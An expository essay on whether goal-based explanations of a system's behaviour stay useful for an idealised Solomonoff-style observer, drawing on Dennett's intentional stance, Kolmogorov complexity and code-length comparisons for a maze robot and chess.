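# Whether goal explanations of behaviour survive for observers with unlimited computing power

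## What are goal hypotheses, device hypotheses and Solomonoff-style observers?

People explain what a system does in two broad ways. They can name a goal and work out what a system with that goal would do, as when a spectator says that a chess program moved its queen to win. Or they can describe a mechanism that turns inputs into outputs, as when a plumber says that the valve opens once the float drops. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called the first approach the intentional stance and contrasted it with a physical stance. On his view, the difference between an agent and a mechanism is largely in how an observer explains it.

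*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) works through three of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly give the parabola that a falling stone follows, while someone who says that the stone wants to reach the ground still has to explain why it takes that curve. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is simpler to describe by its goal. A mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, while the goal of winning at Go takes one line to state.

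A description can be simple because it is short to write down or because it is quick to use. Human observers rarely need to distinguish the two, but an observer with unlimited computing power has no reason to care about speed. Dennett's critics feared that such an observer would have no use for goals at all. Algorithmic information theory, the mathematics of program length, can make exact the question of whether shortness alone is enough to keep goals useful.

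### A robot in a maze

A small robot is in a maze of square cells, one of which holds a charging point. At each step, a sensor reports which cell the robot is in and where the nearby walls are, and the robot then moves up, down, left or right. The reports are its inputs and the moves are its outputs. Its history at any moment is the record of its inputs and outputs so far.

A *policy* is the full rule for what the robot does after every possible history. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, writes it as π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h. A policy covers what the robot would do if someone blocked the main corridor, even if nobody ever does, so an observer who watches one run sees only a small part of the policy.

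A *utility function* is the precise version of a goal. It assigns a number to each course of events, for example 1 if the robot reaches the charging point and 0 if it never does. Many authors instead use a reward function, which assigns a number to each step, and add up the numbers.

A *world model* describes the environment the robot plans in: the layout of the maze, what the sensor reads in each cell, and what each move does. It represents the robot's beliefs and can be false. In Levine's example, a pizza delivery drone has a map that mislabels a highway as the destination, so it sets the pizza down in traffic even though its goal is harmless.

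A *planner* takes a goal and a world model and returns a policy. For the robot, it might be a routine that searches for the shortest path. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, hold the environment fixed and define a planner as a function from reward functions to policies. The definition doesn't require a planner to plan well, so a routine that looks only one step ahead is still a planner. In their account, a person's planner includes all of their rationality, irrationality and bias.

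A *goal hypothesis* about the robot consists of a utility function, a world model and a planner, and the planner's output is the predicted policy. A *device hypothesis* states the policy directly, for instance "go straight on until there is a wall ahead, then turn right". The two kinds of hypothesis can predict the same moves, and so can two different goal hypotheses. Suppose the robot always issues the command "right" in an open corridor. It may be trying to reach the right-hand end with a correct model of its own wheels, or the left-hand end with a model that has the wheels wired backwards. Hypotheses that predict the same behaviour fit the data equally well, so any preference between them must rest on something else.

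### Program length and the unlimited observer

Algorithmic information theory measures simplicity by the length of programs. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and halts on a fixed universal computer (one that can run any program). A very short program can print a million 1s. Legg (2008), in *Machine Super Intelligence*, estimates that the digits of π need a program at least ten times as long, which is still far shorter than the digits themselves. Fair coin tosses can rarely be compressed much. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, shows that a code chosen in advance has less than one chance in a million of shortening a run of them by more than 20 bits. Similarly, the complexity of a policy is the length of the shortest program that takes any history and returns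 the probabilities of the next move.

A program that is short on one computer can be long on another. The *invariance theorem*, which Kolmogorov, Solomonoff and Chaitin proved independently in the 1960s, limits this difference. If an emulator of computer B can be written in c bits on computer A, then putting the emulator in front of any program for B turns it into a program for A. So K on A is at most K on B plus c, and c does not depend on the string. This fixed added length is called an *interpreter constant*, and the same method can turn one class of hypotheses into another.

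Grünwald warns that the theorem is of little use for small samples, where the constant c can outweigh everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann add that c can be arbitrarily large, since anyone can design a language in which a favourite hypothesis has the one-character code "0". The theorem also applies only to computers that can run each other's programs with a fixed number of extra bits. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, describes a universal computer that fails this condition because it does useful work only on programs written out twice in a row. It can compute anything, but it doubles every complexity, so no constant bounds the difference. Even for computers that meet the condition, a claim that some goal "takes 40 bits" is meaningless unless the computer is specified. Claims about what happens as a history grows without limit are much safer.

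Ray Solomonoff asked how an observer who knows nothing in advance should bet on the next symbol of a sequence. His answer starts from a computer running a random program whose bits come from tosses of a fair coin. A given program of n bits comes up with probability 2^(−n), which is its weight in the *Solomonoff prior*. No valid program may be the beginning of another, which keeps the weights from adding up to more than 1. The prior probability of a string is the total weight of all programs whose output begins with that string. Short programs tend to dominate this total, but as *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* stresses, a hypothesis can also gain weight from a great many equivalent longer programs. Running time doesn't affect a program's weight, so one that needs a billion years per symbol has the same weight as an equally long one that needs a microsecond.

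A *Solomonoff-style observer* begins with these weights and updates them by Bayes's rule, multiplying each program's weight by the probability it gave to what happened. This observer predicts very well. Legg sets out Solomonoff's theorem that, for an infinite binary sequence from any computable random source, the expected squared errors in the observer's probabilities add up to no more than about 0.35 times the complexity of the source. For a source with a 1,000-bit description, the total is below 350.

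No such observer can exist, because K is uncomputable. Vitányi gives a short proof. Suppose that a program could compute K. Then another program could use it to search for the first string with complexity of at least one million, and print that string. But stating the number "one million" takes about 20 bits and the search routine has a fixed length, so for a large enough target the whole program is far shorter than the complexity of the string it prints, which is a contradiction. A real computer can approach K from above by running all the candidate programs for longer and longer and recording the shortest one that has printed x so far. But some shorter program may still be running, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop, so the computer can never determine how close its estimate is to K.

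"Unlimited computing power" thus means more than a very fast machine, since no program can compute this observer's predictions exactly, however fast it runs. The idealisation is still the right one for the question about goals because it removes computational effort entirely. If a goal hypothesis helps even this observer, it cannot be by saving computation.

### Code length as odds

Grünwald's tutorial describes data with the help of a hypothesis in two parts. The first part states the hypothesis and takes L(H) bits. The second states the data given the hypothesis and takes L(D|H) bits. The sum is the *code length*. The second term has a natural formula, L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H), where P(D|H) is the probability of the data under the hypothesis. These L(D|H) bits are the *residual bits*, which encode whatever the hypothesis fails to predict.

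For the robot, a hypothesis that treats all four moves as equally likely leaves 2 residual bits per step, or 200 bits over 100 steps. A second hypothesis gives one move a probability of 90% at each step and splits the rest evenly among the other three. Each correct prediction adds about 0.15 bits to its residual, and each wrong one adds about 4.9. If it is right on 90 of the 100 steps, its residual is about 63 bits. Its total is then lower than the first hypothesis's as long as stating it takes less than about 137 extra bits.

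Code lengths determine the odds between hypotheses because the Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis of L(H) bits the weight 2^(−L(H)). Under Bayes's rule, this weight is multiplied by the probability of the data, which gives 2 to the power of minus the whole code length. The odds between two hypotheses are then 2 to the power of the difference between their code lengths. A 10-bit difference gives odds of 1,024 to 1, and a 20-bit difference gives odds of about a million to 1. The odds are the same whether the saving comes from a shorter hypothesis or from better predictions.

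*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses this arithmetic against goal hypotheses, in response to the worry that one with a hidden agenda might enter a learned causal model of the world. The paper points out that adding just 10 bits of instructions for an agent divides the model's prior weight by 1,024. That is correct when the model predicts well without the goal, because the goal then only adds length. But a goal that replaces a long description of mechanism shortens the hypothesis and so raises its prior weight.

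### The two mixtures

One goal hypothesis against one device hypothesis would be an unfair contest, since the outcome would depend on which two somebody happened to pick. Orseau and colleagues compare whole classes. A device, in their definition, is any function that takes the history so far and returns probabilities for the next output. They give each device d a weight w(d), with the weights adding up to 1, and take the weighted average of the predictions:

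D(outputs | inputs) = the sum over all devices d of w(d) × d(outputs | inputs)

For a Solomonoff-style observer, the devices are all programs of this type, and w(d) is 2^(−length of d). This mixture learns quickly because, if an ℓ-bit program describes the robot correctly, the mixture's residual exceeds that program's by at most ℓ bits, however long the observer watches.

The second mixture runs over goals. For each utility function u, a planner works out the best action at every step in a given environment, which yields a policy π(u). The planner may slip now and then, choosing something other than a best action with a small probability. The weighted average is

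G(outputs | inputs) = the sum over all goals u of w(u) × π(u)(outputs | inputs)

Orseau and colleagues give candidate goals equal weight when the list is short. They note that an observer could also put a Solomonoff prior on the reward functions, which is the version that matters for observers with unlimited computing power.

They then give each mixture a prior probability of one half. Bayes's rule leaves a very plain formula for the probability that the system is a goal-pursuer:

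P(goal | history) = G / (G + D)

Suppose that G gives the robot's moves a probability of 2^(−30) and D gives them 2^(−40). The probability of the goal class is then 1,024/1,025, or 99.9%. No single goal has to stand out, because if twenty goals explain the moves about equally well, all twenty contribute to G. Orseau and colleagues call the resulting probability subjective because it depends on the weights the observer starts with. In their trials on a simulated grid, which used far narrower classes than "all programs", it clearly favoured goals on some paths and devices on others.

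The vertical bar in D(outputs | inputs) means that neither mixture gets any credit for predicting the inputs, because the maze, or the experimenter who built it, supplies them. An observer who puts a wall in the robot's way learns about the robot only from what it does next. In *Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation*, Ortega (2026) applies the same rule to an agent that learns by acting. The agent updates its beliefs on the world's responses but not on its own choices. An output may depend on earlier inputs but never on later ones. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) uses this rule with the roles reversed. Its model of an environment takes the agent's actions as given and assigns probabilities to what the agent perceives, and those probabilities may not depend on future actions.

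Goal hypotheses also need the bar for another reason. Levine's drone has a false map, and the best goal hypothesis about the drone includes that map, because it explains why the drone landed on the highway. If the observer also scored predictions of the inputs, this hypothesis would lose probability because of the drone's error whenever the drone's camera showed something that the map left out.

Let the goal's lead after t steps be log₂ G − log₂ D, the number of bits by which the goal mixture's description of the first t outputs is shorter than the device mixture's. A lead of zero means even odds. The question is whether, for an observer with unlimited computing power, the lead ever rises above zero, how many bits it can reach, and whether it lasts as t grows. Much of the answer depends on which lengths the weights count. The weights in G count the length of the goal but not of the planner,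 whereas a device program that plans its moves must contain its own planner. The interpreter constant bounds this extra length.

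## Why might goals drop out for an observer with unlimited computing power?

The suspicion that goals are only a convenience for observers with limited computing power comes from Dennett's definitions. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagines someone playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. From the *physical stance*, the player uses the laws of nature and the actual state of the circuits to trace the energy of each keystroke through the machine until it prints a reply. Dennett thought this would be a herculean labour, but possible in principle. From the *design stance*, the player works through the program's instructions, assuming that the hardware carries them out. From the *intentional stance*, the player credits the machine with information about the board and with the goals of chess, works out the best move, and expects the machine to make it.

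Dennett's intentional stance yields a goal hypothesis, while his design and physical stances yield device hypotheses. In the goal hypothesis, the world model is the information credited to the machine, and the planner works out the best move. Dennett held that the choice between stances is pragmatic. A repairman has reason to use the physical stance, and an opponent has reason to use the intentional one. He also wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategy of someone trying to predict it. Taken literally, this means that whether a thing has goals depends partly on the observer.

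In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) discusses a lectern. Someone could predict that it will stay put by saying that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. The prediction is correct but worthless, because whoever makes it already knew that lecterns don't move and chose the beliefs to fit. Dennett answered that with people, animals and chess computers, the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what they will do. This distinguishes them from the lectern, but the answer relies heavily on practical limits that may not apply to an observer with unlimited computing power.

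The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians for whom the physical stance is practical, because they find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. Where people see brokers and bids on Wall Street, the Martians see clouds of subatomic particles, and they can calculate days in advance what ink marks will appear on the tape that records the closing Dow Jones average. They never need to treat anyone as a believer. It seems to follow that people have beliefs and goals only for observers with human limitations. Dennett wanted to resist this conclusion, but *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a forum summary of his essay, accepts part of it, namely that whether a system has intentions depends on what the observer can model.

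### What the Martians miss

Daniel Dennett replied that Martians who saw only particles would miss a pattern that is objectively there. If they watched a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors by telephone, they could predict the exact movements of his fingers and vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other movements and vibrations, by him or by somebody else, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. A Martian who didn't see this would have failed to notice something about the market, however good its predictions were.

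Dennett's second example is a contest between a Martian and an Earthling. Both watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. Her side of the call makes it clear that someone is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner. She asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine and drive carefully. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle in a paper bag. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after following the particles along the whole route, including a junction five miles away where the car brakes just in time to avoid a collision. The Earthling knows nothing about the junction, so the Earthling's correct prediction looks like magic to the Martian.

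Dennett saw that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who enters a contest with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and a wish to win. He thought this supported his view, since beings that observe, theorise and communicate must see at least themselves as intentional systems. An audience member in Oxford raised another problem, that the Martian could include the Earthling in its calculations and foresee the Earthling's prediction word for word. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism with so little information about the car could produce a true sentence about it.

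The Martian makes no wrong predictions in either example, but it doesn't understand why much cruder predictions also succeed. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, defends Dennett by arguing that aliens who could predict people atom by atom would still lack something explanatory if they didn't know that the intentional stance allows far simpler predictions. That may well be right, but it does little to help us choose between the goal and device hypotheses. The goal's lead is a count of bits of successful prediction, so a gap in understanding that never causes a wrong prediction doesn't change it.

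### Shorter than the bit map

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, used algorithmic information theory to define the missing pattern. He printed six pictures of 900 dots each, all with the same five black bars but with different amounts of random noise. A *bit map*, which lists the colour of every dot, takes 900 bits for any picture. For a nearly clean picture, it's much shorter to say "five bars" and list the exceptions. If the noise flips one dot in a hundred, the exceptions take about 73 bits. If it flips one in four, they take about 730 bits. If it flips half of them, the exceptions take all 900 bits, so mentioning the bars doesn't shorten the description. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

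The quoted clause removes the observer's abilities from the definition. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, similarly distinguishes how far the data can be compressed, which is a mathematical fact, from the best compression for a particular user, which also depends on the user's aims and on how much computation the compression takes to use. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* argues that compressibility defined by Kolmogorov complexity also doesn't depend on the choice of computer. That is true only up to the interpreter constant, which can outweigh the differences in length between descriptions of a 900-dot picture.

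Being more efficient than the bit map is a low standard, however, and many descriptions of the same data can meet it. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts a high error rate. Brown finds some order in what Jones regards as noise, so he uses a more complicated pattern and is wrong only 5% of the time. Dennett says that both patterns are real and both bettors will get rich. He leaves the choice between them to taste and convenience, and Jones can argue for his pattern by pointing out that Brown's takes more work.

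A Solomonoff-style observer gives no weight to how much computation Brown's predictions take. Suppose Jones is wrong on a quarter of the dots. Correcting his errors then takes about 0.81 bits per dot, while correcting Brown's takes about 0.29, a difference of some 470 bits over 900 dots. Brown's description is shorter in total if stating his pattern takes less than 470 extra bits, and with enough data it is shorter however long the pattern takes to state. Goals are usually like Jones's pattern, simple but quite noisy. Dennett's criterion lets them count as real, but a goal hypothesis also has to compete with every other short description.

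Dennett's largest example has a further difficulty. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that switch on or off at each tick depending on how many of their eight neighbours are on. A general-purpose computer can be built in it from on the order of 10¹³ cells, and such a computer could play chess. Someone who recognises the chess player can guess its next move in their head instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. Dennett calls this saving stupendous, but it saves only calculation. The rule of the game takes a few lines to state, and together with the starting grid it fixes every later state. For an observer who knows the starting grid and can compute freely, the later ticks add nothing to the code length, so describing the pattern as a chess player can't shorten their description.

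Chess could still help to describe the starting grid. If someone assembled the machine from standard parts to run a particular chess program, its description is far shorter than a list of 10¹³ cells. But it is shorter because the design is known, and a machine built to play badly, or to do nothing of interest, might have an equally short description.

### The rock and the blob

McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief‑Goal Psychology*, object that Dennett's Martian seems to reason only forward, computing each state of the particles from the one before. Such a Martian would also be amazed by predictions about simple physical events. Suppose an Earthling sees nothing on a rugged slope that could stop a rolling rock, and predicts that the rock will cross a line painted halfway down. The Martian reaches the same answer by calculating every bounce. It is as puzzled as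 it was by the dinner prediction, because the Earthling knew none of those details. Nobody thinks the rock has beliefs, so the Martian's puzzlement can't show that it has overlooked beliefs.

This objection is stronger against the telephone call example than against the stockbroker example. The rock's possible paths across the line all pass through a place that is easy to describe physically, whereas the many ways of ordering 500 shares have no such description in common. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a requirement based on this difference, the "unity condition", under which intentional concepts are legitimate only when they unify otherwise disparate episodes.

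The only person in McGregor and Chrisley's own thought experiment is the observer, a scientist who knows physics but has no mental concepts. A mechanism releases a ball at the top of a rugged surface, at a set angle and speed. The ball rolls down and drops from one of two chutes, 10 cm apart, within 5 seconds. A small blob of unknown composition starts each trial from the same spot on the floor. The scientist never sees the blob's path. Her data are which chute the ball fell from, when it fell, the blob's top speed and its position when the trial ends at 6 seconds. In over 90% of trials, the blob is directly under the ball's chute within 5 seconds, and it never exceeds a certain speed.

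She now starts a new trial, with release settings that she knows will send the ball to the left chute, and has to say which half of the floor the blob will be in after 3 seconds. Suppose the blob's top speed is 2 cm per second and the line dividing the floor is 5 cm from each chute. If the blob will be under the left chute at 5 seconds, it can be at most 4 cm away from it at 3 seconds, so it must already be in the left half. With a top speed of 3 cm per second, she couldn't rule out the right half. McGregor and Chrisley call this method *temporal interpolation*. It fills in the middle of a process from its beginning, its usual end and a limit on what can happen in between, without any knowledge of the blob's insides.

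An appendix gives a lower bound on the reliability of a similar inference. Half the release settings favour the left chute and half the right, and the ball takes the favoured chute 99% of the time. The blob ends up under the ball's chute 90% of the time, and it can't travel right and end up on the left. The blob misses the ball in 10% of trials and the ball takes the wrong chute in 1%, so the settings favour left while the blob goes right in at most 11% of trials. Since the settings favour left in 50% of trials, the blob goes left in at least 39 of every 50 of those, or 78%. Full knowledge of the mechanism would give an exact figure rather than a bound.

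The scientist could avoid mentioning where the ball ends up by listing the release settings after which the blob goes left and those after which it goes right. But the surface is so irregular that the list would look arbitrary, while "the blob ends up under the chute that the ball falls through" takes one line. McGregor and Chrisley note that the description in terms of the end state would have no advantage if the ball went whichever way the mechanism pointed it.

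### How false beliefs enter

The second version of the experiment rules out the possibility that the blob is simply drawn to the ball by something like magnetism. In this version, the surface is inside a lead-lined box that hangs from a few cables in a vacuum chamber. The box is open when the mechanism releases the ball and closes soon afterwards. The scientist then switches on a magnetic field inside the box, which diverts the ball from chute 1 to chute 2.

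Simple interpolation predicts that the blob will head for chute 2, because it usually ends up where the ball does. But the scientist also knows that distant things can affect the blob only through what reaches its surface, and the lead and the vacuum block almost every way for the field to reach it. If the blob starts in the same internal state and the same influences arrive at its surface, it should move just as it would have without the field. So she expects it to be on the chute 1 side at 3 seconds, and in the story she is right.

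Her prediction combines an outcome, being under the ball, with an imaginary world in which the blob's movements would produce that outcome. The outcome serves as a goal and the imaginary world as a belief, which is false because it leaves out the magnet. Children face a similar problem in the Sally–Anne test, where a doll called Anne moves a marble to another box while its owner, Sally, is away. Simple interpolation predicts that Sally will go to the box where the marble is now, while the improved method predicts that she will go to the box where she left it.

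One of McGregor and Chrisley's sufficient conditions for goal-like and belief-like explanations is that interpolation is the most practical way to predict the system. This again depends on what is practical, which leaves open whether the condition is still met when the observer can compute anything.

### Unlimited computation without the microscopic state

Nozick's Martian can carry out any calculation, and it also knows the microscopic state of everything it watches. By Wallace's count, fully describing even a few centimetres of fluid takes 6 × 10²⁴ real numbers, and no amount of computing will recover them from the fluid's visible behaviour. An observer could have either power without the other. A laboratory with a perfect scan of a brain and a slow computer would know the brain's state but be limited in what it could calculate from it. A Solomonoff-style observer can carry out any calculation,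 but it sees only a system's inputs and outputs and has to infer everything about the inside from them.

Nozick's objection fails for this observer, at least in its original form. The Martian can ignore goals because it starts from the particles and runs the laws forward. The Solomonoff-style observer doesn't know where the particles are, so it can't do this. It can consider hypotheses about them, but a hypothesis that specifies a great many microscopic details is very long and so has a tiny prior weight. The observer is in the same position as the scientist with her unopened blob, except that it can work out everything each hypothesis implies. If someone also gave it the mechanism, a device hypothesis could refer to the mechanism instead of describing it, which would change the comparison.

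The missing knowledge is also why an observer with unlimited computing power should care about short descriptions. *Choosing between the long and short informational routes to psychological explanation* (Champagne, 2013) contrasts a long route, which deduces everything from a complete initial state, with a short route through beliefs and goals, which is compressed and noisy. An eliminative materialist, who expects neuroscience to replace talk of beliefs, can reasonably prefer the long route because it never departs from the facts. Champagne ultimately rejects this position, arguing that no science can do without compression. But the eliminativist's preference makes sense only for someone who has the complete initial state. Anyone else, however powerful their computer, has to divide their confidence among possible mechanisms, and the Solomonoff prior gives more to those with shorter descriptions.

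Dennett's arguments from convenience don't apply to an observer with unlimited computing power. He points out that it's easy to predict that someone will duck when a brick flies at them, but intractable to trace the photons and neurotransmitters involved. Such an observer gains nothing from the easier method unless it is penalised for running time. His point that intelligent beings must see themselves as intentional systems doesn't apply either, because a Solomonoff-style observer is a weighted sum of programs and has no view of itself.

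The telephone call example still partly supports goal explanations when computing power is unlimited, because the Earthling used much less information than the Martian as well as less computation. An observer who hears only the call has no data about particles to track, but the hypothesis that the caller wants to bring the boss home to dinner makes the car's arrival likely. A device hypothesis with the rule that cars tend to arrive after calls of this kind also makes it likely. The example doesn't settle which hypothesis gives the shorter description of everything else the caller does.

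In the stockbroker example, the answer depends on what the observer records as output. If the record contains only orders, a goal that predicts the orders may account for nearly all of it. If it contains finger movements, the goal leaves most of them unexplained. Suppose describing the movements takes 1,000 bits beyond what the order implies. A device hypothesis that predicts only the order leaves the same 1,000 bits unexplained as the goal does, so they cancel out when the two are compared. But a device hypothesis that also predicts the movements could save up to 1,000 bits on every call. That saving remains even though other movements would have served equally well.

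McGregor and Chrisley's objection to reasoning only forward doesn't apply to the Solomonoff-style observer, which combines the predictions of every program that still has weight, whatever method the program uses. If all the likely programs predict that the blob will be under the left chute at 5 seconds, and none predicts that it will move fast, then their combined prediction for 3 seconds puts it in the left half. The observer can therefore interpolate by ordinary Bayesian updating, without needing a separate skill.

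Their one-line description of the blob, however, is "under the chute that the ball falls through", which refers to an event that hasn't happened yet at 3 seconds. A hypothesis in either mixture may use only inputs that have already arrived, so it must predict the chute from the ball's release, using the laws of motion and a map of the surface. The one-line description omits the bits needed to specify these laws and the map only because the scientist already knew where each release setting would send the ball. A goal hypothesis must include those bits in its world model, and a device hypothesis also needs them unless it lists the outcome of each release setting.

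The argument about false beliefs doesn't depend on the observer's computing power, because the blob can't respond to a magnet whose effects never reach it. The argument doesn't favour goals either, because the magnet is not among the blob's inputs, and a device hypothesis that uses only the ball's release also predicts that the blob will go to chute 1. The two hypotheses differ in how they describe the blob's own machinery. McGregor and Chrisley remark that the blob must somehow turn its first information about the ball into information about the right chute, despite the complicated surface. A goal hypothesis describes this process with a world model, a goal and a planner, and its advantage depends on how many bits a direct description of the same machinery would take.

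## How can a short goal and a general planner replace a long mechanism?

A program can reproduce a system's behaviour without storing a list of responses. It can store the goal, a world model and a general search routine, and work out each response when the situation comes up. The length of this program limits how complex the policy can be:

K(π*) ≤ K(u) + K(μ) + c

Here u is the utility function, μ is the world model, π* is the policy the planner returns, and c is the length of a brute-force planner.

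The proof builds one program from the planner, followed by the shortest program for u and the shortest program for μ. The three parts need no separators, because no valid program is the beginning of another. When the combined program receives a history, it lists every sequence of actions and observations that could follow, up to some last step, and uses u to score each one. It then works backward from the last step, keeping the action with the highest score wherever the system has a choice and averaging the scores with the probabilities in μ wherever the world responds. When it gets back to the present, it outputs the best action. The same planner works for every u and μ, so c doesn't depend on them.

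*Jelly Bean World* (2020), which describes a simulated grid for testing agents that never stop learning, includes a short version of this proof. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, proves a similar bound for environments that contain other agents, such as the opponent in a game. That bound also includes the complexity of the number of steps, which is usually small, since 1,000 takes only about 10 bits in binary.

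### What the bound requires

The planner must be able to compute u and μ and to stop searching. A finite horizon guarantees that it can stop, and so does discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If each step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, all the rewards after step 688 together make up less than a thousandth of the most the system could earn, so the planner can ignore them. With four actions to choose from at each step, it still has to compare about 10^414 sequences, but that matters only to an observer who cares about running time.

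According to *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), an optimal policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and observations. But a program can't always compute one, because two actions may be equally good. Either action would be optimal, but a program comparing their values to more and more decimal places can never rule out a difference at the next one. The proof in *Jelly Bean World* avoids this problem by assuming that the best action stops changing once the horizon is long enough. Leike and Hutter show that if the environment is computable, a program can at least compute a policy within any chosen margin of the optimum. The problem doesn't arise in a maze or a game of chess, because the values are whole numbers that a program can compare exactly.

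The planner also needs a fixed rule for ties, such as "take the first action in alphabetical order", and the bound covers only the policy that follows this rule. Other optimal policies can be far more complex. Suppose the charging point is in one corner of an empty grid of 100 by 100 cells. Two moves are equally good in 99 × 99 = 9,801 of the cells. An engineer could toss a coin for each of these cells and build the results into the robot. The robot would always take a shortest path, but its policy would have a complexity of about 9,800 bits. Orseau and colleagues split the probability equally among the best actions, so each two-way tie adds 1 residual bit. A device hypothesis also needs 1 bit per tie, to record the coin toss.

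### A maze of 10,000 cells

Suppose the robot's maze has 100 by 100 cells, the robot's move depends only on which cell it is in, and it breaks ties as the planner does. A choice among four moves takes 2 bits, so a table with a move for every cell takes 20,000 bits. Naming the goal cell takes about 13 bits. The planner's length depends on the computer, but we will assume that a shortest-path search takes 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. If the observer already has the map, the goal hypothesis takes 2,013 bits, about a tenth as many as the table.

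Without the map, the world model has to include the walls. If each cell is a wall with probability 0.3, independently of the others, the map takes 0.88 bits per cell, or about 8,800 bits in all, so the goal hypothesis grows to about 10,800 bits.

This is still well below 20,000, but walls make the table shorter too. The robot never stands in the 3,000 or so wall cells, so the table needs only 7,000 entries, which take 14,000 bits. The robot's sensor also reports nearby walls, and neither kind of hypothesis has to predict the inputs. A device hypothesis can therefore rule out moves into walls and record only a choice among the open neighbours. This choice takes about 1.4 bits on average, so the table shrinks to about 9,800 bits. For a single maze whose map the observer lacks, the table is about 1,000 bits shorter than the goal hypothesis.

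### Breaking even on observed moves

These figures are for the whole policy, but the observer only has to describe the moves it has seen. A record of T moves takes at most 2T bits without any hypothesis. A 2,013-bit goal hypothesis that predicts every move therefore saves bits only after about 1,000 moves, or about 5,400 if the hypothesis has to include the map.

If every journey ends at the same charging point, the observer has to see the robot move from about 1,000 different cells before the goal hypothesis breaks even. Repeated visits to a cell don't count, because the robot makes the same move each time and a device hypothesis has to store that move only once. One journey is much too short, since even a shortest path from corner to corner of an empty grid has only 198 moves, which take 396 bits to record. Journeys between randomly chosen cells average about 67 moves, so fifteen of them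 would contain about 1,000 moves, but many journeys to the same charging point will pass through the same cells.

The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* works out a similar break-even point for tables that store inputs as well as outputs. If every string is different, a table for n tests needs at least 2n × log₂(2n) bits, or about 1,530 bits for 100 tests, however long the strings are. A program that computes the function stays the same length no matter how many tests it passes, so it is shorter than any table when there are enough tests, though a table may be shorter when there are only a few. The robot's table grows more slowly than the tables in the post, adding at most 2 bits per new cell, because the observer already has the inputs and only needs to record the moves.

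### Using the same planner in many mazes

When the robot moves to another maze, the goal hypothesis can use the same planner, while a response table needs a new set of entries. Suppose the robot receives a map of each new maze as one of its inputs, so the observer has it too. If the charging point is in a new cell each time and the map doesn't show it, the goal hypothesis needs 13 more bits for each maze. With the charging point on the map, "go to the charging point" works in every maze and needs no extra bits.

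The totals below are in bits and cover complete policies in mazes with random walls and an unmarked charging point. The table in the second column uses the wall sensor, and its total leaves out the short rule about open neighbours.

| Mazes | Response tables | Goal hypothesis, observer has the maps | Goal hypothesis, observer lacks the maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,800 | 2,013 | 10,800 |
| 3 | 29,300 | 2,039 | 28,500 |
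| 10 | 97,800 | 2,130 | 90,300 |
| 100 | 978,000 | 3,300 | 884,600 |

If the observer has the maps, the goal hypothesis gains almost the full length of a table with each maze. Without them, it moves ahead at the third maze and then gains only about 950 bits per maze, because each maze needs a new map nearly as long as the table.

A robot that crosses each maze once shows the observer only a small part of its policy. Suppose a crossing takes 70 moves, which a device hypothesis with the wall sensor can record in about 100 bits. With the map available, the goal hypothesis saves nearly 90 bits per maze, so it needs about 23 mazes to make up for the length of the planner. Without the map, encoding all the walls would take 8,800 bits, far more than recording a single crossing. The observer can get a shorter code by averaging over every map in which the observed route would be best, because walls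 that made no difference to the route then add nothing to the code length.

Seeing the robot in several mazes also helps to show whether it has a table inside. The forum post *robust finite policies are nontrivially structured* points out that for every finite environment, some finite table performs arbitrarily close to optimally, so we can't infer a system's structure from good performance in one environment. The post instead considers how performance changes as the environment grows. A planner of fixed size can continue to work in larger mazes after a table of fixed size has run out of entries.

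### Chess

The gap between planner and table is far larger in chess. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a perfect player of each kind. The planner considers every legal move, every reply and so on to the end of the game, then works backward to find whether each position is won, drawn or lost. Every line of play ends because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The table is a "dictionary" that gives the right move for each of roughly 10^43 positions.

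Shannon dismissed both exhaustive search and a table listing a move for every position as impractical. With 30 legal moves in a typical position and 40 moves by each player, there are about 10^120 lines of play, and a machine that checked a million per second would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. An observer who counts only the bits needed to describe each method has no reason to treat them as equally bad. Arbital's *Solomonoff induction*, an introductory dialogue, describes Shannon's search as a short program that would solve chess on a "hypercomputer", an ideal machine that finishes any finite computation immediately.

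Existing chess programs suggest how short the goal, rules and planner could be. Toledo Gutiérrez's *Toledo Atomchess Game* presents a 326-byte program that generates moves and searches three moves ahead, counting both players' moves. A 779-byte (6,232-bit) version adds castling, en passant captures and promotion to a queen. A perfect player would also need the fifty-move rule and promotion to other pieces, and it would have to search to the end of the game, but it could leave out the code for the screen and keyboard. The goal, rules and planner together should therefore take several thousand bits on a computer with instructions like those of an ordinary processor.

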